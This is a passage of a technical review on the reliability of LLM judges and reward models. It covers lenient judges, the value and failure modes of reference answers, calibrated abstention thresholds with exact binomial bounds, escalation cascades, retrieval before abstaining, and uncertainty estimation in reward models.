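For a judge that approves answers, the dangerous error is accepting a wrong one. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) studied this error in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first tested what the judges knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the usual effect was smaller. On a subset that people also graded,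 the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

Ratings have the same problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges that scored one response at a time and found that their scores bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look good on their own.

A judge can also be this generous and still have high accuracy. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. If 90% of outputs are correct, a judge with those rates has an accuracy of about 89%, slightly below the 90% that a program would score by approving everything.

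### JudgeBench, then and now

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had already tested judges on responses that are objectively right or wrong but hard to tell apart. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on only some attempts. This gave 350 pairs of one right and one wrong response, covering general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). Because the same model wrote both responses, a judge couldn't rely on differences in style.

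Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit for a tie or for contradicting itself. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts, and the best model, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, scored 80.9%. A judge that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing.

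Current models do far better. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 84.4% for GPT-5.6 without it. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the original ones because the scoring differs.

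The high scores don't show that current judges can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves, because the pairs come from questions at the limit of GPT-4o's ability, and current models can probably answer most of them. A test of current judges would need pairs from questions at the limit of current models' ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from Sonnet's own responses.

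### What a reference can and can't fix

In Krumdick and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 68%. But when Qwen had the expert's answers, its κ for grading single responses was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them. A judge with a reference only has to compare two texts, which takes much less knowledge than working out the answer.

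Subramanian found a similar effect with 14 "decision models", which answer a yes/no or multiple-choice question about a text with a probability, without writing out reasoning. GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer for each JudgeBench question. Given these answers, eleven of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5. One of the smallest, Kev-4B, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. No expert took part, so this method depends on having a stronger model that can answer the questions.

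Experts may not have to write the references either. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, pooling the results of all five judges. The κ was 0.69 with the experts' own answers, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. Confirmed model answers therefore worked nearly as well as expert-written ones, but someone still has to supply the right answer when the model gets a question wrong.

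Comparing an answer with a reference answer can itself be too hard for a judge. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba et al., 2026) studied Omni-Judge, a model trained to make this comparison for olympiad problems. Mathematicians examined 100 cases in which Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed about an answer by GPT-5. In the cases without a dataset fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In an easy case, it treated two equal fractions as different. In a hard one, the judge had to recognize that n(n+1)/3, rounded up, equals a sum written in a very different form. The two judges disagreed more often as the problems got harder.

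Reference answers help judges most on questions with a single right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. The judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 when it had the relevant knowledge and 0.919 when it had the reference answer instead. Part of the gain from the reference answer is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats it. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, though the effect was not robust.

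Subramanian's results on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, also suggest that references can lower accuracy. Using GPT-5.6's answers as references raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 57.3% to 68.5% but lowered the accuracy of DReX-Max, the strongest decision model, from 87.0% to 81.8%. *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges of agents that use software tools, found that showing judges the correct answer lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

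### When the reference contradicts the judge

A reference also helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. The researchers told 13 judges to grade strictly by the given reference. Each judge saw some responses that matched the original reference and some that matched the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would do equally well with either reference.

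Most did not. The table shows accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from judges rejecting responses that plainly matched the replacement. Larger models weren't reliably better, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen followed the replacement much more consistently. Accuracy usually fell less when the replacement was plausible and more when it was a famous person, perhaps because the judge could more easily tell that the answer was wrong.

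These judges were mostly rejecting false references, which violates their instructions but leads to a correct verdict. When references are used as a remedy, the important case is the one where the judge is wrong and the reference is right. In one part of the experiment, Lee and colleagues took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the replacement reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with both references, so the judges seem to have followed a correct reference even when it contradicted them. Krumdick and colleagues' results also suggest this, since expert answers helped most on the questions that judges had got wrong.

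A reference therefore probably works well when the judge lacks knowledge or holds only a weak belief. It is less certain to work when the judge is confident in a false answer, such as the name of an official who has left office since the judge was trained.

A judge told to trust the reference answer can reject a correct answer when the reference is wrong. In 11 of the 100 disagreements that Ballon and colleagues' mathematicians examined, the reference was wrong or incomplete. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers m and n where mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed four pairs, but there are others, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 gave a more general answer that included them, but GPT-5 mini, as the judge, marked it wrong because it had been told to trust the reference.

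The safest response to such a conflict is to report it. In one of Krumdick and colleagues' tests with wrong references, GPT-4o wrote that the reference had confused annuities with retirement accounts, then approved the response anyway. The approval was right, but the prompt allowed only "correct" or "incorrect", so the judge had no verdict that would flag the faulty reference for correction.

### Is checking easier than solving?

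The usual argument for relying on a judge is that recognizing a good answer takes less ability than producing one. Tan and colleagues tested this by having models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge pairs of answers to them. Overall, three of the four models had scores within about two points on the two tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored seven points higher as a judge, but the results differed by subject.

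| Model | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

A mathematical error is often visible in a particular line, but a bug may appear only on an input that the judge would have to think of. The comparison is rough, because there are only 42 coding pairs and a judge had to be right in both orders. It also compares averages, so it can't show whether a judge graded correctly the same questions it could solve. Krumdick and colleagues compared individual questions and found that judges had little ability to grade single responses to questions they couldn't answer. GPT-4o and Llama did somewhat better when they were told that exactly one of two responses was right, with κ of 0.30 and 0.39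 on questions they had got wrong, but an approval judge has no guarantee that any response is right.

Code isn't always harder to check. *JURIST* (2026) trained a small judge to choose among four programs written by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Choosing at random solved 76.0% of the problems, and a perfect judge would have solved 87.0%. The trained judge solved 84.7%, which closed 79% of the gap. On the other 13% of problems, none of the four programs worked, so a judge that must choose one will always be wrong.

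The strongest model is also not always the best checker. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 matched human pass/fail grades on 85.5% of written proofs, and the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B matched them about as often. The frontier models were better only at ranking proofs by quality.

Checking seems to be easier when the response contains the evidence needed to test it. For example, a judge can go through a proof line by line. In the lease question, nothing in the response shows that it applies the right accounting rule, so the judge must already know the rule. Even when the response contains all the evidence, checking it can take as much work as solving the problem. In Subramanian's tests, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it gave its verdict immediately and 84.0% when it reasoned first.

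### Did the judges know they were out of their depth?

Krumdick and colleagues' study doesn't show whether LLM judges recognize the questions they can't answer. The experts could answer "not sure", but the judges couldn't, and the researchers didn't ask the judges how confident they were. The researchers took the majority of five verdicts for each response. Disagreement among the five could have signaled that a verdict was unreliable, but they didn't report whether it did. JudgeBench has a similar gap because it counts a tie as an error, so a judge that admits it can't separate two responses scores no better than one that confidently picks the wrong one.

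Stable verdicts are not enough to show that a judge is competent. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts when they judged the same pair of responses again, yet both strongly favored those in a particular position.

Ballon and colleagues found that judges could penalize a correct refusal. Sixty-one of their problems had originally come with a picture, and for 28 of these GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to solve them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies as incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 as incorrect.

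Subramanian did measure confidence. For two of the better decision models, Jev and pplx-decider, it separated right verdicts from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the benchmark. Sending the least confident 17% of cases to Opus 5.5 was enough to match Opus's accuracy on LLMBar, a test of whether responses follow instructions. On JudgeBench, these models were wrong on just under a fifth of the pairs, but sending 60% to Opus still left the combined accuracy at 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. Many of the errors on these harder pairs were therefore hard to tell from correct verdicts by confidence.

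## Judges that abstain below a calibrated threshold

A confidence score that only partly separates right verdicts from wrong ones can still be useful if the judge rules only on the cases where it is most confident. To set the cutoff, developers usually take a set of cases with known answers and look for the most lenient threshold that keeps the selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, below a chosen limit. Unlike Chow's rule, this method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because it uses the confidence score only to rank the cases.

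### Deriving the threshold

The developer first chooses the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, δ. The judge then rules on every labelled case, and the developer records the judge's confidence and whether its verdict matched the label.

The search starts at a strict threshold. Suppose the judge accepts n cases there and gets k of them wrong. The observed error rate k/n may be low by luck, so the developer calculates an upper bound for the true rate. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate R at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

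Σ C(n, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

With 5 errors in 100 accepted cases and δ = 5%, the bound R is about 10.2%, which is too high to certify a 10% limit. With 4 errors, R falls to 8.9%, which meets the limit. If there are no errors, the equation becomes (1 − R)ⁿ = δ. Since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, 29 accepted cases without an error are enough to certify 10%. If there is one error, certifying 10% takes 46 cases. A 5% limit takes 59 cases without an error.

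If the bound is below the limit, the developer tries a more lenient threshold, and continues until the bound passes the limit. A hypothetical search with 500 labelled cases and a 10% limit might go like this:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
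| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 11.1% |

The search stops at 0.85, and the developer uses 0.90, for a coverage of about 40%. A developer who looked only at the observed rates would have chosen 0.85 or a more lenient threshold. The search also fails at the first threshold if fewer than 29 cases meet it.

### Trying many thresholds

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If a developer tries many thresholds and picks the most lenient one that passes, the chance that a bad one has passed by luck can be much higher than 5%.

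The strict-to-lenient search avoids this problem if the developer fixes the order in advance and stops at the first failure. The search can then end on a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing.

If the search for a threshold may continue after one fails its test, the tests need a correction. The simplest, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With ten thresholds, each test must have 99.5% confidence, and certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes 51 cases without an error instead of 29. With a million thresholds, it takes 160 cases.

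With both kinds of search, the guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score makes the judge decline more cases. Suppose a judge is wrong on 25% of all cases and its confidence is a random number. Its error rate is then about 25% above every threshold, so the bound almost never falls below a 10% limit and the judge ends up declining everything. With a better score, more of the errors fall at the low end, so the judge can accept more cases before it reaches the limit.

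### Escalating to a stronger judge

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied this method to judges that choose the better of two responses. The labels were human preferences, decided by majority when several people had rated a pair, so the guarantee covered agreement with people.

Two of GPT-4-turbo's confidence signals were weak on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot responses. Its verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, and the probability it gave to its verdict had an AUROC of 0.64. A replacement method, simulated annotators, shows the judge five pairs with one person's preferences and asks it to predict that person's choice on a new pair. The judge repeats this with examples from four other people. The confidence score is the preferred response's average probability across the five predictions. This method raised the AUROC to 0.72.

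Simulated annotators may not work for the reason the name suggests. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the improvement didn't come from imitating particular people. Perhaps it came just from averaging several prompts. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with paired summaries, the method barely improved the ranking (0.755, compared with 0.731 for the verdict's probability). It did reduce the calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039, but choosing a threshold from labelled cases doesn't require low calibration error.

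A judge that isn't confident enough can pass the case to a stronger judge instead of abstaining. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B judged first, followed by GPT-3.5-turbo and then GPT-4-turbo, and the system abstained only if all three fell below their thresholds. Jung and colleagues set each threshold using the labelled cases that the earlier judges had declined. Because any of the three thresholds could fail, each judge was allowed a third of the total failure probability, δ, of 10%.

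The experiment used 500 labelled cases and was repeated with 1,000 random splits of the data. At a 90% agreement target on TL;DR, the system covered 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs, close to the rate the theory guarantees. Choosing a threshold for GPT-4-turbo from its observed error rate, without a bound, gave 57.7% coverage, but only 47.5% of runs met the target. The bound seems to have reduced coverage very little, although the two systems also used different judges.

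On conversations from Chatbot Arena, with an 85% target, the strongest model, GPT-4-turbo, gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. The system still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair, because each judge answered five prompts per pair. With one prompt per judge, it cost about a third less than using GPT-4-turbo alone, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

Jung and colleagues also had three to five people rate each of a sample of these pairs. On average, 90% of the raters chose the majority's response when the system had given a verdict, and 81.5% did when it had abstained. With so few raters, coin flips would produce an average majority of 69% to 75%. The 81.5% figure therefore suggests that people were split on many of the pairs where the system abstained, and a stronger judge can't settle those by knowing more.

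The guarantee also held when the labelled and test cases contained responses from different models. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. But the conversations came from the same platform, so this is a much smaller change than a new subject or an optimizer searching for the judge's errors.

### A retest that missed its targets

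Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the experiment with open models, including GPT-OSS-120B as the final judge. They set an 85% agreement target and tested two cascades on each of four datasets. With simulated annotators, the system should have met the target in about 90% of runs. The actual share ranged from 37% to 91% across the eight settings and reached 90% in only two of them.

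Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that a judge's agreement with humans rises with its confidence. In one of their tests, Llama3-8B didn't agree with people most often on the pairs where it was most confident. They trained a small network to order the pairs better, using about 3,000 additional examples per dataset. This raised the success rate in all eight settings, but the rate was still below 90% in six of them.

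A bad ordering can't fully explain the missed targets, because the argument for fixed-sequence testing holds for any ordering of the cases, and a bad one should only lead to more abstention. Some misses are expected, since a run counts as a success only if the observed agreement on its test cases reaches 85%, and that can fall short by chance even when the true rate is high enough. But with the verdict's probability as the confidence score, both cascades accepted well over half of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and missed the target in every run. It seems more likely that the labelled and test cases differed in some way, or that the search departed from the strict sequence. Until someone finds the cause, a developer should check a threshold on fresh labelled cases before relying on it.

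Confidence is harder to interpret when a judge chooses among many responses, because the judge's probability is spread over all of them. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this by first using labelled cases to build a shortlist that very probably contains the response people prefer. The judge then either picks one response from the shortlist or abstains.

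### Asking in both orders

Judges that compare two responses often favour whichever comes first or second, and this bias can look like confidence. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, therefore ask the judge about each pair twice, with the order swapped. They average the two probabilities that response A is better and use the entropy of the average as the uncertainty score:

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)].

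Suppose a judge gives response A a 95% chance of being better when it comes first, but only 25% when it comes second. The average is 60%. Its entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the judge looks much less confident than it would if A were only shown first.

This measure, called bidirectional preference entropy, helped some judges much more than others. It adds little when a judge already gives similar answers in both orders. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, its AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.704 for the probability from one order, 0.600 for simulated annotators and 0.450 for verbalized confidence. For Llama-3.1-70B, its AUROC was 0.744, compared with 0.741 for the probability from one order.

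SCOPE also sets its threshold differently. With a 10% error limit, the number of errors among the accepted labelled cases can be at most one less than a tenth of the number accepted. Subtracting one leaves room for one future error. SCOPE therefore allows nine errors in 100 accepted cases, while the exact bound at 95% confidence allows four.

SCOPE can be more lenient because its guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, while the exact bound gives 95% confidence in the threshold the developer actually chose. In tests with a 10% limit, SCOPE's average error rates were 9.7% to 9.9%, so quite a few individual runs must have exceeded the limit. A developer who calibrates once and then deploys the judge probably wants the exact bound's stronger guarantee. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*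 (2026) also builds on this family of methods, and its judge returns both responses when it abstains, optionally for a human to compare.

At the 10% limit, coverage on MT-Bench was 24.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 54.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. Without abstention, these two judges were wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. On RewardBench, where the judges made fewer errors without abstaining, coverage was 59.4% and 93.5%, respectively. Badshah and colleagues removed every pair that people had called a tie, so the guarantee covers only pairs with a clear preference. In practice, a judge would also be given ties, which couldn't be identified and removed in advance.

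### Searching before abstaining

If a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, it may be able to look the fact up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad tested this in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) on factual questions, where the judge decided whether an answer was true without seeing a reference. The system accepted the verdict if the judge's uncertainty was below one threshold. Otherwise, it searched the web for the question, added the top three results to the prompt and asked the judge again. It accepted the new verdict if the uncertainty was below a second threshold, and abstained if not.

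The experiment tested four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. It used half the questions to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. In one test, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With a 20% error limit, it gave a verdict on 7% of the answers without search and 82% with search.

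The table gives the coverage of the Qwen3-8B judge with search at different error limits. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

| Questions | Answers by | 5% limit | 10% limit | 15% limit | 20% limit | 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 12% | 63% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 44% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 24% | 82% | 100% |
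| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 10% | 25% | 47% | 73% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 4% | 49% | 74% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 11% | 31% | 47% | 65% |

Coverage falls as the error limit gets stricter, and it is lower on the harder questions. At limits of 15% and above, it is usually also lower for answers from the stronger Llama model, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot. At a 5% limit, which is still a lot of errors for an approval judge, the system abstained on nearly everything except some trivia.

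The sharp rise for Natural Questions reflects the judge's accuracy more than its self-knowledge. On Qwen3-8B's answers, the judge was right 54% of the time without search and 79% with it. A judge with an error rate of about 21% can meet a 25% limit without declining any cases, and needs to decline only a few to meet a 20% limit. To meet a 10% limit, it has to identify cases where its error rate is about half the usual rate, and its confidence was good enough to do this for only 2% of cases.

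### Where the extra coverage came from

Three controls without search only partly support Badshah and colleagues' claim that the increase in coverage came from the retrieved evidence. On HotpotQA at the 20% limit, the judge alone covered 5% of cases, and 7% when asked to check its own verdict. When given the search prompt with the results left blank, it covered 57%, compared with 74% with real results, so most of the improvement on this benchmark came from changing the prompt. This may be because an empty list of results makes a lenient judge more willing to reject an answer, much as moving the threshold helped the judge that approved every argument.

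Search increased the judge's uncertainty in 14% of cases on PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects, 20% on TriviaQA, 28% on Natural Questions and 29% on HotpotQA. This can be appropriate, because the results were sometimes only partly relevant or the sources disagreed, and an overconfident judge should then become less certain. The second threshold lets the system abstain in such cases.

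Search can't correct an error that the judge makes with enough confidence, because the system accepts the verdict without searching. In one example, Qwen3-14B approved the answer that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this a "well-documented fact". It changed its verdict when it was given search results that named Johnny Depp. In deployment, it would get those results only if its confidence in the first verdict were below the threshold.

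Badshah and colleagues also repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA three months later to test whether the thresholds would still work as the web changed. Many of the top pages were different, but with the old thresholds, average error rates stayed below every limit and coverage changed by at most six percentage points.

### How much of the coverage is guaranteed?

The 82% figure doesn't come with the full guarantee. The system searched over pairs of thresholds, of which there can be a million with 1,000 labelled cases, and took the pair with the highest coverage among those whose own bound was below the limit. The exact bound is valid for any one pair chosen in advance, but not for a pair selected by this search.

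With a Bonferroni correction, coverage at the 20% limit fell from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. It hardly changed on the two easier benchmarks, TriviaQA and PopQA, but at a 10% limit it fell from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA and from 87% to zero on PopQA.

Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is much too strict, because neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same cases. They are probably right, since the average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every setting they tested, even without the correction. But without it, the 82% is an experimental result rather than a certified one. A developer who wants a certified result could choose a pair of thresholds on half of the labelled cases and test only that pair on the other half. This needs no correction, though it leaves fewer cases for the final test.

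A better confidence signal can recover some coverage. Badshah and colleagues' main experiments used the entropy of the judge's probabilities for "true" and "false", but they also tried a LoRA-trained confidence predictor like Kapoor and colleagues'. With a 10% error limit, the predictor raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44%. With a 5% limit, it raised coverage on PopQA from zero to 71% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 12% to zero. Average error rates stayed within the limits with every signal. These comparisons used the uncorrected search.

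### What the guarantee covers

All these methods guarantee agreement with a set of labels, which may be wrong. In *Trust or Escalate* and *SCOPE*, the labels are human preferences. If people prefer a confidently worded wrong answer to a hedged correct one, a judge that agrees with them will prefer it too.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a 7-billion-parameter model labeled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference key. For Qwen3-14B judging Natural Questions at a 15% limit, coverage was 56% with these labels and zero when an answer had to match the key's wording exactly. Exact matching marks many correct answers as wrong, which makes the judge appear to err more often. A model that compares answers can also mislabel them, but the guarantee is calculated as if its labels were correct.

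As in selective classification, the guarantee holds only on average, over cases like the labelled ones. If the task, the judge or the model it evaluates changes, the developer needs new labels and a new threshold. This is difficult for a judge used in training, because the model it evaluates keeps changing. The method also can't be used where no one can supply labels.

A judge can have a low overall error rate even when many of its approvals are wrong. Suppose a judge rejects 800 answers, 20 of them wrongly, and approves 200, 80 of them wrongly. Its overall error rate is 10%, but 40% of its approvals are wrong.

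Developers can set separate error limits for a judge's approvals and rejections. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a tutorial for the Python library MAPIE, does this with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer contains a fabrication. The judge clears answers below a lower threshold, flags answers above an upper one and abstains in between. The tutorial requires at least 85% of cleared answers and 80% of flagged ones to be classified correctly. With thresholds of 0.40 and 0.50, the judge abstained on 8% of the test cases, and 92.9% of its clearances and 87.3% of its flags were correct. The scores are simulated, so these figures illustrate the method but don't show how well a real judge would perform. An approval judge would need a much stricter limit on clearances, and its developer would need enough labelled approvals to certify that the judge meets it.

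## Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

A threshold for abstaining needs a confidence score, and an ordinary reward model doesn't supply one. It gives each response a single number, and only the difference between two numbers has a meaning. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for paired comparisons. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

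P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being the one a human prefers. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible.

As with an LLM judge's confidence, a reward model's 50% probability that one response is better than another can mean that the two are equally good or that the model can't tell which is better. A reward model may score two summaries of a news story at 1.2 each because people in its training data split evenly over such pairs. It may also score two answers about Estonian tax law at 1.2 each because it has learned nothing that distinguishes them.

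A reward model's predicted preference for an unfamiliar pair may be far from 50%. If one tax answer is longer and has neat headings, and people usually preferred such answers in training, the model might score the two at 4.2 and 1.2. It then predicts a 95% chance that people would prefer the longer answer, even though it is no better at judging tax law. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the better response in only 46.6% of the hard pairs in RM-Bench, which test whether a model can disregard style.

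### Default scores on unfamiliar inputs

An earlier experiment, reported in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), suggests where such scores come from. The paper starts from the idea that fine-tuning works best on things a model already partly knows. On examples beyond its knowledge, a model can still reduce its training error by learning a blind guess, the single prediction that best fits all the unfamiliar examples. When it is later given an unfamiliar input, it produces that guess.

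They tested this on reward models that predicted whether an answer to a trivia or exam question was right (1) or wrong (0). Half of the familiar training answers were right. The unfamiliar ones were all right in one version of the data and all wrong in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, predictions drifted towards 1 after training on the first version and towards 0 after training on the second, whether or not the answer was right.

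If 70% of the unfamiliar training answers had been right, the model's default prediction would presumably be 0.7, which looks just like moderate confidence in a particular answer. Kang and colleagues didn't test paired comparisons. A model that ignored both responses in a pair would give each a 50% chance of winning, but a model can also guess from length or tone. If longer answers usually won the unfamiliar comparisons, a reward model might rely more on length for questions it knows little about than for those it knows well.

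Developers can use this mechanism by choosing the default score. Kang and colleagues found that overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones, so they built conservative reward models, which avoid high scores on unfamiliar inputs. Language models trained with these wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries than those trained with standard reward models. But a score of 0 can reflect either ignorance or a detected error, and the score doesn't show which, so a low default is not the same as abstention.

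### Adding a second number

To show the difference, a reward model needs an uncertainty estimate u beside its score r. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to get one:

- Twenty small networks read the same internal features of a language model, and u is the standard deviation of their scores.
- Eight sets of LoRA weights each adapt the whole language model, and u is again the standard deviation.
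- One model scores the response 20 times with different random parts of its final features switched off.
- A Bayesian linear head keeps track of how well the training data determine its weights. If z is the list of features and H is a matrix recording which directions the data covered, then u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is large when z points in a direction that few training pairs covered.

A distributional reward model instead outputs a mean and a spread for each response.

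The four methods in *RewardUQ* all give confidence bounds of the form r ± βu, where r is the reward score, u is its uncertainty, and β sets how wide the bounds are. For example, if β = 1, a conventional answer A with r = 2.0 and u = 0.2 has a range of 1.8 to 2.2, and an unusual answer B with r = 2.5 and u = 1.0 has a range of 1.5 to 3.5. Based on the scores alone, the probability that people prefer B is 62%, but given these ranges it could be anywhere from 33% to 85%.

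A pessimistic system compares the lower bounds, 1.8 for A and 1.5 for B, and picks A. A system that refuses to score the pair picks neither, and the pair would have no effect on training. A third system could refer the pair to a stronger judge, which might find that B is better.

Pessimism takes little compute, but it penalizes a good answer for being unusual, and B's score of 1.5 doesn't show whether B is bad or merely unfamiliar. It also fails when every option is equally unfamiliar. If A's uncertainty were also 1.0, the lower bounds would be 1.0 and 1.5, and B would win, as it does without the penalty. In training methods that compare several responses to the same prompt, a penalty shared by all of them cancels out. Refusal and referral still change the outcome on a wholly unfamiliar prompt, because they depend on the size of u rather than on differences in u between responses.

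Measuring u by the spread of an ensemble's scores can be misleading, because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores. One member may score two responses 5 and 4 while another scores them 1 and 0. Both predict a 73% chance that the first response is preferred, yet their scores are four points apart. Xu and colleagues point out that a large spread may therefore reflect either ignorance or just a different choice of zero. The small-network and LoRA ensembles in *RewardUQ* address this with a penalty that keeps scores centred near zero. Another solution is to measure uncertainty about the comparison instead of the separate scores.

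### Which estimates rise on unfamiliar data?

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, which gives each response a mean score μ and a spread σ. To compare two responses, PURM averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both score distributions. It needs no uncertainty labels, because widening the spreads raises the probability of the human's choice when the model ranks a training pair wrongly, and narrowing them raises it when the ranking is right.

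PURM's uncertainty is not σ itself but the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of many other responses. For two responses, the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

It equals 1 for identical distributions. When both spreads are 1, it is 0.61 for means two points apart and 0.01 for means six points apart.

Sun and colleagues compared reward models' uncertainty on ordinary chat and on five unfamiliar datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was lower on the chat and higher on the unfamiliar data. An ensemble of five reward models and a Bayesian model with several heads each had about the same uncertainty on all the data.

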